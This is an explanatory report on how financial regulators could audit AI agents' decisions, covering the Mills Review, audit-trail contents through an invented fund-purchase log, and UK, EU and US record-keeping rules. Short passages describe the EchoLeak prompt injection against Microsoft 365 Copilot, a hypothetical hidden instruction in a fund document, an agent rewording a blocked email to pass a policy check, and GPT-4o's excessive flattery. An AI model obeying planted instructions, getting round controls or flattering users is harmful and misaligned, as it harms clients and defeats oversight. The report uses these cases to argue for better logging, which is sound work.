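# How regulators can audit the decisions of AI agents in financial firms and across the market

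## What does it mean for a regulator to audit an AI agent's decisions?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking steps and using tools, with some freedom over how it does so. Banks, insurers and investment firms have begun to use agents to prepare recommendations, answer customers and, in a few cases, carry out transactions. A supervisory audit of such an agent is a regulator's inspection of what the agent did, on whose authority and with what result. Regulators have long inspected the files of human advisers for similar purposes, and an inspector can also ask a human adviser to explain her decisions. With an agent, the inspector depends on the audit trail, a time-ordered record used to reconstruct the agent's actions. AI models may answer similar questions differently at different times, so asking the agent again may not establish what it did the first time.

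An audit trail has two uses, with different requirements for the firm that keeps it. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), distinguished them in *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), a review for the FCA's Board. Mills wrote that regulators and consumers both need to understand "what an agent did, on what authority, and with what result". That knowledge can resolve a single customer's complaint. Combined across many customers and firms, it also gives the FCA a way to detect systemic patterns.

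Suppose an agent recommends that a customer move £20,000 of savings into a share fund, the fund falls, and she complains. Whoever decides the complaint needs a detailed record of her case, showing what she asked for, what information the agent had about her, what it recommended and what happened to the money. Now suppose that agents at thirty firms steered cautious savers into the same fund in the same month. Each case might look defensible on its own, and a supervisor would see the pattern only by comparing the files. That comparison is possible only if all thirty firms recorded the same facts in the same way, which they may not have done even if each firm's records are good enough to decide a complaint.

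Mills spends two sentences on "supervision and audit at scale", the last and shortest of the six building blocks he thinks AI-run finance needs. The first five are data, identity, delegated authority, payments and liability. Elsewhere he recommends that the FCA develop standards for how firms should provide evidence of an agent's behaviour, the operation of controls and the outcomes for customers. He leaves the hard part, the content of those standards, to the FCA.

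### The Mills Review

The FCA Board asked Mills how advances in AI could change retail (consumer) financial services by 2030 and beyond. The FCA published the resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), on 6 July. For the review, Mills's team took responses to an engagement paper between 26 January and 24 February 2026, drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, ran focus groups and compared approaches abroad. The report makes seven recommendations but sets no rules, and the FCA's Board and executive decide what to do with the recommendations.

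Mills concludes that the UK's regulatory framework remains sound but comes under strain as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them. He expects the largest change across the system as a whole, where many firms rely on similar models and no single firm can see the combined effect. Firms told him they wanted clearer interpretation of existing rules, not a new regime. Their answers are better evidence of what they want than of whether the rules will cope, since regulated firms seldom ask for stricter ones. The FCA also has an interest, because several recommendations would give it new tools or powers.

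The FCA has since published two documents of its own. *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects good and poor practice from the FCA's supervisory work and its contact with industry. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November and sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop agentic products. The FCA also plans to become an "agentic regulator", according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. This plan echoes Mills's proposal for an Agentic Supervisory Model, in which the regulator uses AI to watch firms and markets almost continuously while humans make the decisions.

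### What the rules ask of a firm that advises

The UK divides financial supervision by subject. The FCA is the conduct regulator. It authorises firms, monitors how they treat customers and behave in markets, and takes action against those that break the rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees prudential resilience, roughly whether banks and insurers can absorb losses and stay in business. A conduct supervisor would care about how the £20,000 recommendation affected the customer, even if it were the only one. A prudential supervisor would care mainly if the firm had made so many similar recommendations that paying compensation could put it out of business.

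Much then depends on whether the agent gave advice. In the UK, regulated financial advice means a personal recommendation that takes account of someone's individual circumstances, such as "You should put £20,000 into this fund", and a firm needs FCA authorisation to give it. Guidance provides information or narrows the options without making a personal recommendation, as in "Share funds can fall in value, so people often keep emergency money in cash". Targeted support is a newer category between the two, in which a regulated firm may make a recommendation on pensions and investments designed for a group of consumers with common characteristics. Mills puts the share of consumers who use traditional advice at about 9%, and this low take-up explains much of the interest in automating it.

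When a firm gives advice, its personal recommendation must be suitable, meaning that it fits the client's needs, means and tolerance for risk. The FCA's detailed rules for investments are in chapters 9 and 9A of its conduct of business rulebook, and mortgages and debt advice have separate rules. Suitability concerns the recommendation at the time the firm made it. If the customer had no other savings and needed the £20,000 for a house deposit in six months, the share fund was a poor fit even if it later rose. An inspector therefore cannot judge suitability from the investment's performance alone, and needs the facts that the agent had about the client, and those it should have asked for, when it made the recommendation.

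The Consumer Duty covers more than advice. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must design products that meet customers' needs, offer fair value, communicate so that customers can make informed decisions, and provide the support customers need to benefit from what they bought. A firm can follow its own procedures fully and still fall short, because the Duty focuses on what happens to customers. To check compliance, a supervisor has to track customers' outcomes after the sale and compare them across groups, including customers with vulnerable characteristics.

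Under the Senior Managers Regime, named individuals are accountable for the parts of a firm they run. The firm sets out each senior manager's remit in a Statement of Responsibilities, the FCA approves the appointment, and the manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in that area. AI does not change this in principle. As Mills notes, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has confirmed that AI systems lack legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute an agent. An audit therefore has to examine, as well as the software, what testing the manager ordered, which warnings she received, and what she did about them.

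### Five roles for the human

How hard these questions are to answer depends on how much the agent does alone. Mills sorts uses of AI by what the human still has to do. He credits this approach to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a July 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. The same saver and her £20,000 can illustrate his five roles.

As an operator, she uses AI as a tool, asking it to explain the fund's charges and doing everything else herself. As a collaborator, she plans with the AI. It compares savings accounts and funds, she corrects an assumption about when she will need the money, and it reworks the comparison. As a consultant, she lets the AI take the lead. It draws up a plan to move the money, asks for her preferences along the way and recommends a course, but she still decides. As an approver, she signs off the application and transfer that the AI has already prepared. As an observer,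 she reads the log of how the agent has been moving money within limits she set some months ago.

By that last stage, the audit depends almost entirely on the mandate, meaning the permission she gave and its scope, limits, duration and means of withdrawal. Because she didn't consider the particular transfer, an inspector can no longer ask whether she agreed to it and must instead establish whether it fell within a permission that was still in force.

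The human in these roles may also be an employee of the firm, and the employee's role may differ from the customer's. For example, a human adviser might approve each trade in a portfolio while its owner only observes.

Mills rates how well five sets of rules hold up at each role. One set defines the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not. Another covers operational resilience and requires firms to keep important services running through disruption.

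| Rules | Operator | Collaborator | Consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Effective | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point |
| Consumer Duty | Effective | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point | Possible arbitrage |
| Regulatory perimeter | Effective | More complex | Emerging pressure point | Pressure point | Possible mismatch |
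| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Pressure point | Possible system-level failure |

When he introduces his recommendations, Mills summarises these ratings as showing that existing levers work at the operator, collaborator and consultant stages, and that pressure arrives at the approver and observer stages. That summary is fair for the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, but a little too optimistic for retail advice. Personal recommendations first appear at the consultant stage, and Mills's own ratings describe the boundary between advice and guidance as blurring there, before any agent handles a customer's money.

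He expects trouble at the far end mostly because of problems with evidence. A senior manager stays accountable for an agent that acts alone, but she may struggle to show that she had meaningful control over it. A customer who consented once may not understand the thousands of small decisions that follow, and may suffer a loss before she notices. Human approval helps less than it seems to, because reviewers who are overloaded or lack the right information tend to approve outputs without checking them properly. A record that a person clicked "approve" is weak evidence of oversight unless it also captures what that person saw. These ratings are forecasts based on judgement and consultation, and there has been little practice at the observer stage to test them against.

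### How far firms have deployed agents

The main UK figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys it conducts with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full survey with its detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. Only 2%, or about two firms, had broadly autonomous agents, which can initiate and execute actions in real time with limited human involvement.

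The figures between those extremes matter more for audit. Firms could report several kinds of use: 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. The regulators' categories do not exactly match Mills's roles. An agent that acts within predefined rules while staff check the results afterwards could well fit his observer stage, so the 2% may understate how many firms have reached it. But Mills also warns that vendors call old rules-based workflows "agentic" even when they have little real autonomy, and some of the 46% may be workflows of this kind.

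A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial services firms had AI agents and that 93% of those firms had agents with some autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The autonomy figure differs widely from the UK regulators' figure, most likely because the Alliance and the regulators defined autonomy differently. To decide where to send inspectors, a supervisor would do better to ask what an agent can do without approval than whether the firm considers it autonomous.

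Agents that deal with customers are less common. DIGIT reports that 16% of respondents used agents to automate customer communications, rising to 34% when planned deployments are included. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Consumers may be more ready than firms. In Mills's research, one in five UK adults was already open to AI making decisions for them.

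Many of the AI systems an inspector would want to examine come from outside the firm. Third parties supplied 39% of all reported AI systems, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35%. Only 24% of institutions said they had a deep understanding of these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on a Financial Times report. A firm in that position can give an inspector its contract and the supplier's assurances, but it may struggle to explain why the system produced a particular answer.

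The survey's publishers acknowledge its limits. Firms reported on themselves, and the results describe only those that took part, not the whole sector. The mix of respondents and the scope of the questions also changed between editions, so the rise in the share of firms using AI, from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) to 86% in 2026, is only a rough guide to growth.

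Among full-survey respondents, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, and about the same share reported periodic reviews. Firms would normally overstate their controls when reporting on themselves, so the actual shares may be lower. If a firm does not monitor a system in use, a supervisor who arrives after a complaint has only the raw records to work from, provided the firm kept them.

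## What evidence would a regulator need to reconstruct what an agent did?

Reconstruction means working out from records what an agent saw, did and caused. This should be easier with software than with a human adviser, because a firm can build an agent to record its own activity. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes that point but also finds that visibility into agents remains limited. Recording more does not help much, because a log can run to thousands of lines and still lack the one fact needed to decide a complaint.

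*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers rules that a computer could check, such as a rule that a certain tool needs the user's prior approval. Checking a log against such a rule can show that the agent complied, show that it broke the rule, or leave the question open. If a fact that the rule depends on is missing from every entry that could have held it, the rule is undecidable, however many other events the firm logged. The paper concedes that this is not a deep result, but it matters to firms because nobody can go back and record a fact that the software discarded. A firm therefore has to know what a supervisor will ask before it designs the log.

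### A worked case

In this invented case, a client of an investment firm lets an agent move up to £5,000 a month from his cash savings into funds that charge under 0.5% a year. On 5 October the agent moves £4,800 into Fund A. It saw the fund's charge listed as 0.45%, but the true charge was 0.62%. The client notices in November and complains that the agent ignored his limit. A good log would look roughly like this.

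| Time | Entry | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Sept, 10:02 | Mandate | Client signs: up to £5,000 each calendar month, from cash into funds charging under 0.5% a year, until 31 August 2027 unless he withdraws permission sooner |
| 5 Oct, 09:00:00 | Start of run | A timer starts the agent; its identifier, the firm's legal name, model version, settings and instructions |
| 09:00:01 | Mandate check | Signature genuine, no withdrawal, nothing moved yet in October |
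| 09:00:02 | Client's facts | £31,000 in cash, of which he wants to keep £10,000; investing for ten years; last confirmed 1 September |
| 09:00:04 | Fund data | Request to a data supplier for funds under 0.5%; full reply, with Fund A at 0.45%, last updated 30 June |
| 09:00:06 | Document | Fund A's two-page summary, March version, which describes its holdings but gives no charge |
| 09:00:08 | Limit check | £4,800 is within £5,000; 0.45% is under 0.5%; no human approval needed |
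| 09:00:09 | Order | Instruction to buy £4,800 of Fund A; the trading platform accepts and returns a reference |
| 6 Oct, 16:30 | Settlement | £4,800 leaves the cash account; units of Fund A arrive |
| 9 Nov, 08:15 | Outcome | Client's statement shows a charge of 0.62%; he complains |

Without the fund data entry, the inspector would have the client's limit, the purchase and the 0.62% charge she found by looking up the fund. She would reasonably conclude that the agent had breached its mandate. The stored reply from the data supplier shows that the agent applied the right limit to a wrong figure. The client's complaint still stands, because he owns a fund he had ruled out. But tightening the agent's instructions would not fix the problem, and every other client whose agent reads the same list would remain exposed to the same error. The inspector would instead ask why the firm relied on a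 figure more than three months old.

Along with the snapshot, the regulator would need the fund manager's own dated record of its charges. If Fund A had raised its charge from 0.45% to 0.62% on 20 October, the list would have been correct on the day of the purchase and nobody would have made a mistake.

The extra cost to the client is small. The two charges differ by 0.17 percentage points, or £8.16 a year on £4,800 (£29.76 instead of £21.60) if the holding keeps its value. If the agent made the same purchase every month for a year, the client would have £57,600 in the fund and would pay £97.92 a year more than he expected.

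### Who acted, and on whose authority

An inspector has to establish which agent acted and which firm is responsible for it. This is simple when a firm runs its own agent, but much harder when the agent comes from outside. Mills notes that the UK has no definition of agent identity, no requirement to verify agents and no registry of their operators, so a firm cannot distinguish a customer's agent from an impostor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the missing step "identity binding", in which someone checks the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent or its actions. The link can stay confidential until an authorised party needs it, for example in a legal case.

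An agent instance is the copy of an agent that works for one user, with its own history, memory and tools. Two clients of the same firm may have instances of the same agent that behave differently. If the log records only the agent's name, an inspector with thirty complaints cannot tell whether they come from one misconfigured instance or from a fault shared by every instance.

The mandate shows whether the agent had authority to act. Mills's test is whether the action falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority". A mandate is valid if the client granted it. It is live if it had not expired and the client had not withdrawn it before the agent acted, and properly scoped if the action is within its limits.

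*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce this evidence automatically, using tokens, which are small digital files that one computer presents to another as proof. One token identifies the user, as in an ordinary login, and another identifies the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both, describes what the agent may do, and gives either an expiry date or an address where a bank or fund platform can check whether the user has withdrawn the mandate. An inspector could use the signature as evidence that the mandate was valid and the stated permissions to establish its scope. The firm would also have to save the result of the withdrawal check, because a later check would show only whether the mandate was still in force at that later date.

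Scope is the hardest part to pin down because clients state their wishes in ordinary language. South and colleagues consider such instructions too imprecise to enforce on their own. They suggest that a language model translate the client's words into structured permissions, which the client reviews and conventional software then enforces. They leave the reliability of that translation to future work, so an inspector would want both the client's original words and the structured permissions. "Charging under 0.5%" is ambiguous, for example, because funds commonly quote both a management fee and a higher figure that includes other running costs. If 0.45% had been Fund A's management fee and 0.62% its total charge, the supplier's data would have been right, and the fault would lie in the mandate for not specifying which charge the limit applied to.

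Checking whether a purchase is within the monthly limit also requires facts from outside the transaction. A purchase of £4,800 is within the £5,000 limit only if the agent had moved no more than £200 earlier in October, so the log has to show a running total.

Existing consent systems supply part of this evidence. Open banking permissions in the UK are limited in time and scope and can be withdrawn, but Mills points out that they still assume a person clicks to approve. *AI Identity* (2026) extends this criticism to the main authorisation standards, arguing that they are not designed for agents that act long after any human interaction and call several services in one task. That may overstate the gap. South and colleagues observe that OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets one service keep its access to another while the user is offline. They find that it lacks a way to express whose agent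 is acting and within which limits.

Even a perfectly documented mandate shows only that the client permitted the action. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, includes a foreword by Bryan Zhang, whose research initiative worked on the paper. In it, Zhang separates control over intended outcomes from control over permitted actions. The invented mandate would let the agent put the client's money into a cheap fund that holds only mining shares, but whether that would be sensible depends on the client.

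### What the agent knew

Mills divides the data an agent needs into three categories. Goal data cover what the agent is trying to achieve and for whom. Observation data cover what it can see of the market, the products and the customer's finances, and outcome data cover what happened afterwards. Mills devised these categories to explain how agents work, but an auditor can also use them if she adds records of how the firm set the agent up and who approved its actions.

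An inspector needs the client's circumstances and goals to judge whether a purchase was suitable. The entry at 09:00:02 shows that the client was investing for ten years and wanted to keep £10,000 in cash, so moving £4,800 out of £31,000 left him with well over that amount. Without that entry, she could not tell whether the purchase suited him, even if it stayed within the mandate.

A regulator also needs to know where the agent got each fact. It may have used a form that the client completed last month or its own memory, a store of notes that it carries between sessions and may rewrite. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain, and it recommends recording every read from and write to memory. The paper is about cyberattacks, but the same records would help a regulator trace an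 honest error. If the agent had changed a note from "keep £10,000 in cash" to "keep £1,000 in cash", only a record of the change would show when it happened and what prompted it.

For market and product data, a firm can store either the data or a reference to them. Pustozerova and colleagues accept a version number as the reference, but want a full copy if the source has no version number or the agent can alter it. Fund lists and web pages often change without a version number, so a link would show the inspector today's figure rather than the one the agent used. The inspector cannot consult an official list instead, because no universal machine-readable catalogue of financial products exists, according to Mills.

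Firms also need to keep full copies of retrieved documents because these can contain instructions to the agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden commands. Public accounts described the attack but omitted the details that would explain why the assistant complied. According to the paper, investigators would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts and the outputs to establish that. Similarly, a fund document with a hidden line telling agents to prefer that fund could lead an agent to buy it. If the firm had kept only the document's title, the purchase would look like an odd choice by the agent.

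An agent obtains most of these observations through tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a fund database or a trading platform. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned. They class such an action as covered but not recoverable. In the £4,800 case, the request shows whether the agent asked for the right kind of fund, and the reply shows which alternatives it passed over. Ezell and colleagues would also keep the state of the tool before and after the call, such as the contents of a shopping cart, because a request's effect can depend on what was already there.

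Recording this much need not slow an agent noticeably. Aegis is a checkpoint that inspects each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it. Nian and colleagues report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

### How the firm had set the agent up

Two agents with the same mandate and data may choose different funds because they run on different models or under different instructions. An inspector therefore needs the exact model version, the settings that control how much its answers vary, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any request). Ezell and colleagues cite two cases from 2025 in which a product's behaviour changed under the same name. In April an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and even OpenAI could only hypothesise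 about which changes were responsible. In May a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

For a financial supervisor, the system prompt may be the most revealing item. Suppose the firm had told its agent to favour the firm's own funds wherever they met the client's limits. The purchase would satisfy the mandate and the data would look normal, so the inspector could find the conflict of interest only in the instructions. The inspector would also want the date of every change to those instructions, to work out how many clients each version affected.

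These records do not fully explain why an agent made a choice. In A-Team Insight's *The Missing Audit Trail in Agentic Workflows*, Yiannis Antoniou, who runs the consultancy Lydatum, says that firms can trace what agents do but have no universal way of explaining why. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also capture an agent's written reasoning, including the plans it rejected, though such text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. This gap matters less for judging suitability, because a supervisor can often tell whether a recommendation fitted the client from the client's circumstances and the alternatives on offer.

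### Approvals, actions and results

A record of human approval shows whether a person shared in the decision, and therefore whom the regulator should question. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording how much autonomy the agent had in practice as well as how much its designers intended. For example, a firm might design its agent to seek approval for any purchase above £1,000, but a software update might later switch that step off. They also warn that raw events can be hard to interpret. If a log shows only where on the screen a click occurred, an investigator would also need to establish that an "approve" button was there.

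The record should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and obtains human approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent reworked it to get past a control. The same doubt could arise if a financial agent proposed a fund at 0.55%, was refused, and then found another listing of the same fund at 0.45%.

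The record of an action needs both the agent's instruction and a confirmation from the system that carried it out. Suppose the trading platform had executed the £4,800 order, but its reply never reached the agent, which then tried again. The client would have invested £9,600, almost twice his limit, but the agent's log would show one failed attempt and one purchase. The platform's record of completed trades would reveal the error.

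Outcome data take longest to arrive. The 0.62% charge was discovered five weeks after the purchase, and a poor pension choice might take decades to show. These data also sit in other systems, such as complaint files and client statements, so the firm needs an identifier that links them to the agent's run on 5 October. Without outcome data, a supervisor could confirm that the agent had followed its procedures but miss that the client was paying too much. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs for longer when agents help people make financial decisions, even if nobody has yet reported a problem.

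### When several agents or suppliers take part

The invented log assumed one agent in one firm. Now suppose the client talks to his own assistant, which passes his request to the firm's planning agent. The planning agent asks a research agent, run by a supplier, to find a cheap fund, and the research agent reads the fund list. The planning agent may receive only the sentence "Fund A is the cheapest at 0.45%" before it places the order. The firm's log would contain that sentence, but only the supplier's log would show whether the research agent copied a wrong figure or made one up.

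*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) explains why the evidence is scattered in this way. The company that runs an agent can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, whereas a tool provider sees only the requests to its own service. An inspector may need logs from both, and can check one against the other. If the firm's copy of the supplier's reply gives 0.45% and the supplier's copy gives 0.62%, something went wrong between them.

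An inspector can join such records only if each agent notes who called it and for which task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for requests from one agent to another, with the identities of both agents, the permissions in use, the time, the result, and identifiers for the whole job and for the task that led to the current one. An inspector could use such a record to trace the research agent's query back to the planning agent and then to the client. Ordinary access tokens do not allow this because, as Chan and colleagues note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, each token belongs to one service and cannot connect an agent's dealings with different companies or tie a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

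Authority has to pass down the same chain. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would forbid any agent from passing on more permission than it holds. The client's £5,000 limit might become £4,800 for the agent that places the order and no spending power for the research agent. An inspector would have to check every link, because a valid mandate from the client does not show what the last agent was entitled to do. No standard format for such chains exists yet, and *AI Identity* reports that a US government standards project considers this a gap that blocks adoption by companies.

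Someone must also keep the records consistent with one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns this job to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. That works inside one firm, but the client's assistant and the firm's planning agent have different operators, and neither is in charge of the other. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the difficulties. If the data supplier's clock ran ten seconds fast, for example, its record would wrongly place the fund data after the order.

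Missing records are harder to spot than contradictory ones. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes records that share an identifier, so that an auditor can see exactly which ones are missing. Nian and colleagues are more cautious, and consider it an open problem to distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that this may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. Their caution seems right where a chain of steps crosses company boundaries, because a supplier outside the scheme would leave no visible gap.

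An auditor can only partly recover a lost chain afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe a method that plants a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly. The method also cannot show whether an agent obeyed a rule, and it helps only if the firm installed it beforehand.

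A file that joins all these records contains a great deal about the client, from his savings to his conversations with his assistant. Chan and colleagues propose in *Visibility into AI Agents* that authorities receive only as much detail as their purpose requires, and identifiable records only when the need is compelling. For example, an inspector who wants to know how many other people bought Fund A because of the same wrong figure could ask each firm for a count instead of the clients' files.

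## Which records must firms already keep, and where do they fall short?

Under existing law, an inspector examining the £4,800 purchase of Fund A could probably get the client's signed mandate, a record of his financial circumstances, the completed order and his complaint. She could not rely on getting the data supplier's reply showing a charge of 0.45%, the model version or the agent's instructions. Regulators wrote most record-keeping rules with human advisers in mind, so the rules cover letters, recorded calls, forms and orders. A human adviser got from the client's form to a recommendation in his head, and no rule could require a firm to file those steps. A firm can record an agent's intermediate steps, but few binding rules require it to.

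### Investment rules in the UK and the EU

UK firms must keep orderly records of their business that are sufficient for the FCA to check whether they have met their obligations, including those to clients. This general duty is in chapter 9 of SYSC, the part of the FCA's rulebook on how firms organise themselves. Investment firms must also meet a more specific standard from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and the UK kept this standard after Brexit. It requires them to keep records for at least five years that let the regulator "reconstitute each key stage of the processing of each transaction".

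That standard may not cover the choice of fund, although it sounds close to the reconstruction an auditor of agents would want. Processing a transaction ordinarily means receiving an order, passing it on, executing it and settling it, and the supplier's reply at 09:00:04 came before there was any order to process. The EU's list of minimum records includes client agreements, suitability assessments, orders and communications with clients, but not the queries that software makes while choosing a product. An inspector could argue that the choice of fund was a key stage, but the firm could reply that it had never been told this.

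The suitability rules cover more of the reasons for a decision. Under chapters 9 and 9A of the FCA's conduct rulebook, and under MiFID II in the EU, a firm that advises retail clients must usually give them a written suitability report. For MiFID business, the report outlines the advice and explains how it fits the clients' objectives, how long they want to invest, their knowledge and experience, their attitude to risk and their capacity for loss. Under these rules, the firm remains fully responsible for the suitability assessment when an automated system carries it out.

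This report gives the firm's justification for the advice, which may differ from how the agent reached it. A language model could write a fluent report justifying Fund A after the agent had chosen it, and the report would repeat the wrong charge without showing where it came from.

The client in the worked case might not even get a report for that purchase. He gave the agent discretion to pick funds within limits, which probably makes the service portfolio management rather than advice. The investments must still be suitable, but MiFID II requires periodic statements of how they meet the client's needs, not a report before each trade. As the agent gains freedom, the firm therefore produces less written explanation of each decision, even though an inspector needs more.

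The retention rules also allow firms to delete some records while clients can still complain. For advice under chapter 9, the FCA requires firms to keep suitability records indefinitely for pension transfers, for five years for life policies and personal pensions, and for three years in most other cases. A consumer can generally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and firms, within six years of the event, or later if he only recently had reason to complain. If the firm deleted its file on Fund A after the five-year minimum, in October 2031, the client could still complain until October 2032. Careful firms keep their files longer for this reason, although the minimum periods do not require it.

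The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates securities supervision in the EU, came closest to filling the gap in its May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services. ESMA expects firms to keep comprehensive records of how they use AI, covering decision-making processes, data sources, algorithms and changes over time. The statement interprets existing MiFID II duties without adding new ones, and a firm could meet much of it by describing the system as a whole. That description might name the supplier of the agent's data on fund charges, but the inspector needs to know what the supplier sent on 5 October to decide the complaint.

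The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which the UK has kept, are stricter. They require a firm to record each material change to its trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. These rules may already cover an agent that decides by itself when and how much to trade on an exchange, but they don't cover one that only recommends a fund. If the same requirement applied to advice, an inspector could find out whether someone had changed the agent's instructions the week before the purchase.

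### Rules for US brokers and advisers

In the US, investment advisers must keep records under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule 204-2, and brokers under SEC rules 17a-3 and 17a-4. Advisers must keep client agreements, written communications about their recommendations, any grant of discretion over a client's account and a memorandum of each order, generally for five years. Brokers must keep business communications and order records for at least three years. Regulation Best Interest, which governs brokers' recommendations to retail customers, also requires brokers to keep the information they collected from and gave to each customer for six years after the account closes or the information changes.

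Some of these rules are written as if a person made the decision. The adviser's order memorandum must identify the person who recommended the trade and the person who placed it. If an agent did both, the firm could name the employee responsible for the agent, but an inspector could not then tell from the memorandum which agent acted or which model it ran on.

The duty to keep communications might cover more than its drafters intended. An agent's request to a data supplier is written, leaves the firm and concerns a recommendation, so it arguably counts as a communication. The argument is weaker for a query to the firm's own database or a note in the agent's memory. The SEC's rules predate such exchanges and do not specify how to treat them. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, it also did not require brokers to document their reasons for every recommendation, though it encouraged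 them to do so for riskier ones.

In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology that would have closed part of this gap. Firms would have had to keep a list of the technologies they used with investors, including the date they introduced each one and the date of each material change. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers under the SEC's oversight, addresses AI agents directly in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. The report warns that multi-step reasoning by agents can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, and suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI more broadly, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. These suggestions cover several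 of the entries missing from the formal rules, but the report creates no new legal obligations.

The table compares the evidence from the October purchase with the binding rules. "Not named" means no specific provision requires the item, although a general duty to keep sufficient records might still cover it.

| Evidence | UK and EU investment rules | US rules for brokers and advisers |
|---|---|---|
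| The mandate | Client agreement, kept at least as long as the relationship lasts | Advisers keep agreements and grants of discretion |
| Check that the client had not withdrawn it | Not named | Not named |
| Client's circumstances | Suitability records | Brokers keep what they collected; advisers keep related correspondence |
| Supplier's reply and fund document | Not named | Not named, but may count as communications |
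| Model version, settings and instructions | Not named for advice; software changes recorded for algorithmic trading | Not named |
| Refused or failed attempts | Not named | Not named |
| The order | Detailed records, five years | Order memoranda, five years for advisers and three for brokers |
| The complaint | Complaint records | Brokers keep written complaints |

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

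The EU's AI Act is the main law that requires automatic logging specifically for AI systems. The requirement applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, so it can help a financial supervisor only if a firm's system is in that class.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Two are financial: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The list expressly leaves out AI that detects financial fraud. It does not include investment advice or portfolio management, so an agent that recommends or buys funds is not high-risk for doing so, but the list would cover the agent if it also assessed whether the client could borrow money to invest. The Commission can add uses to the annex only if they fall within the broad areas already covered and pose a comparable risk.

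Article 12 requires that systems on the list be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider of such a system, the company that develops it or has it developed, to keep the logs that are under its control. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer, while one that builds its own is usually both provider and deployer.

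Article 12 describes the purpose of the logs more clearly than their contents. The logs must record events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system once it is on the market, and to the deployer's own monitoring. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act lists minimum contents, including the period of each use and the input data that produced a match. It has no list for credit or insurance. Two lenders could therefore both comply even if one stored every input to a credit decision and the other stored only the score and the time.

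Providers and deployers must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is short for finance, because a borrower whose application failed on 5 October might not learn until the following summer, after the minimum period had expired, that the lender had used someone else's debts. However, the Act requires financial institutions to keep the logs as part of the documentation they already keep under financial services law. The longer financial retention periods probably then apply, although the Act is not explicit about this.

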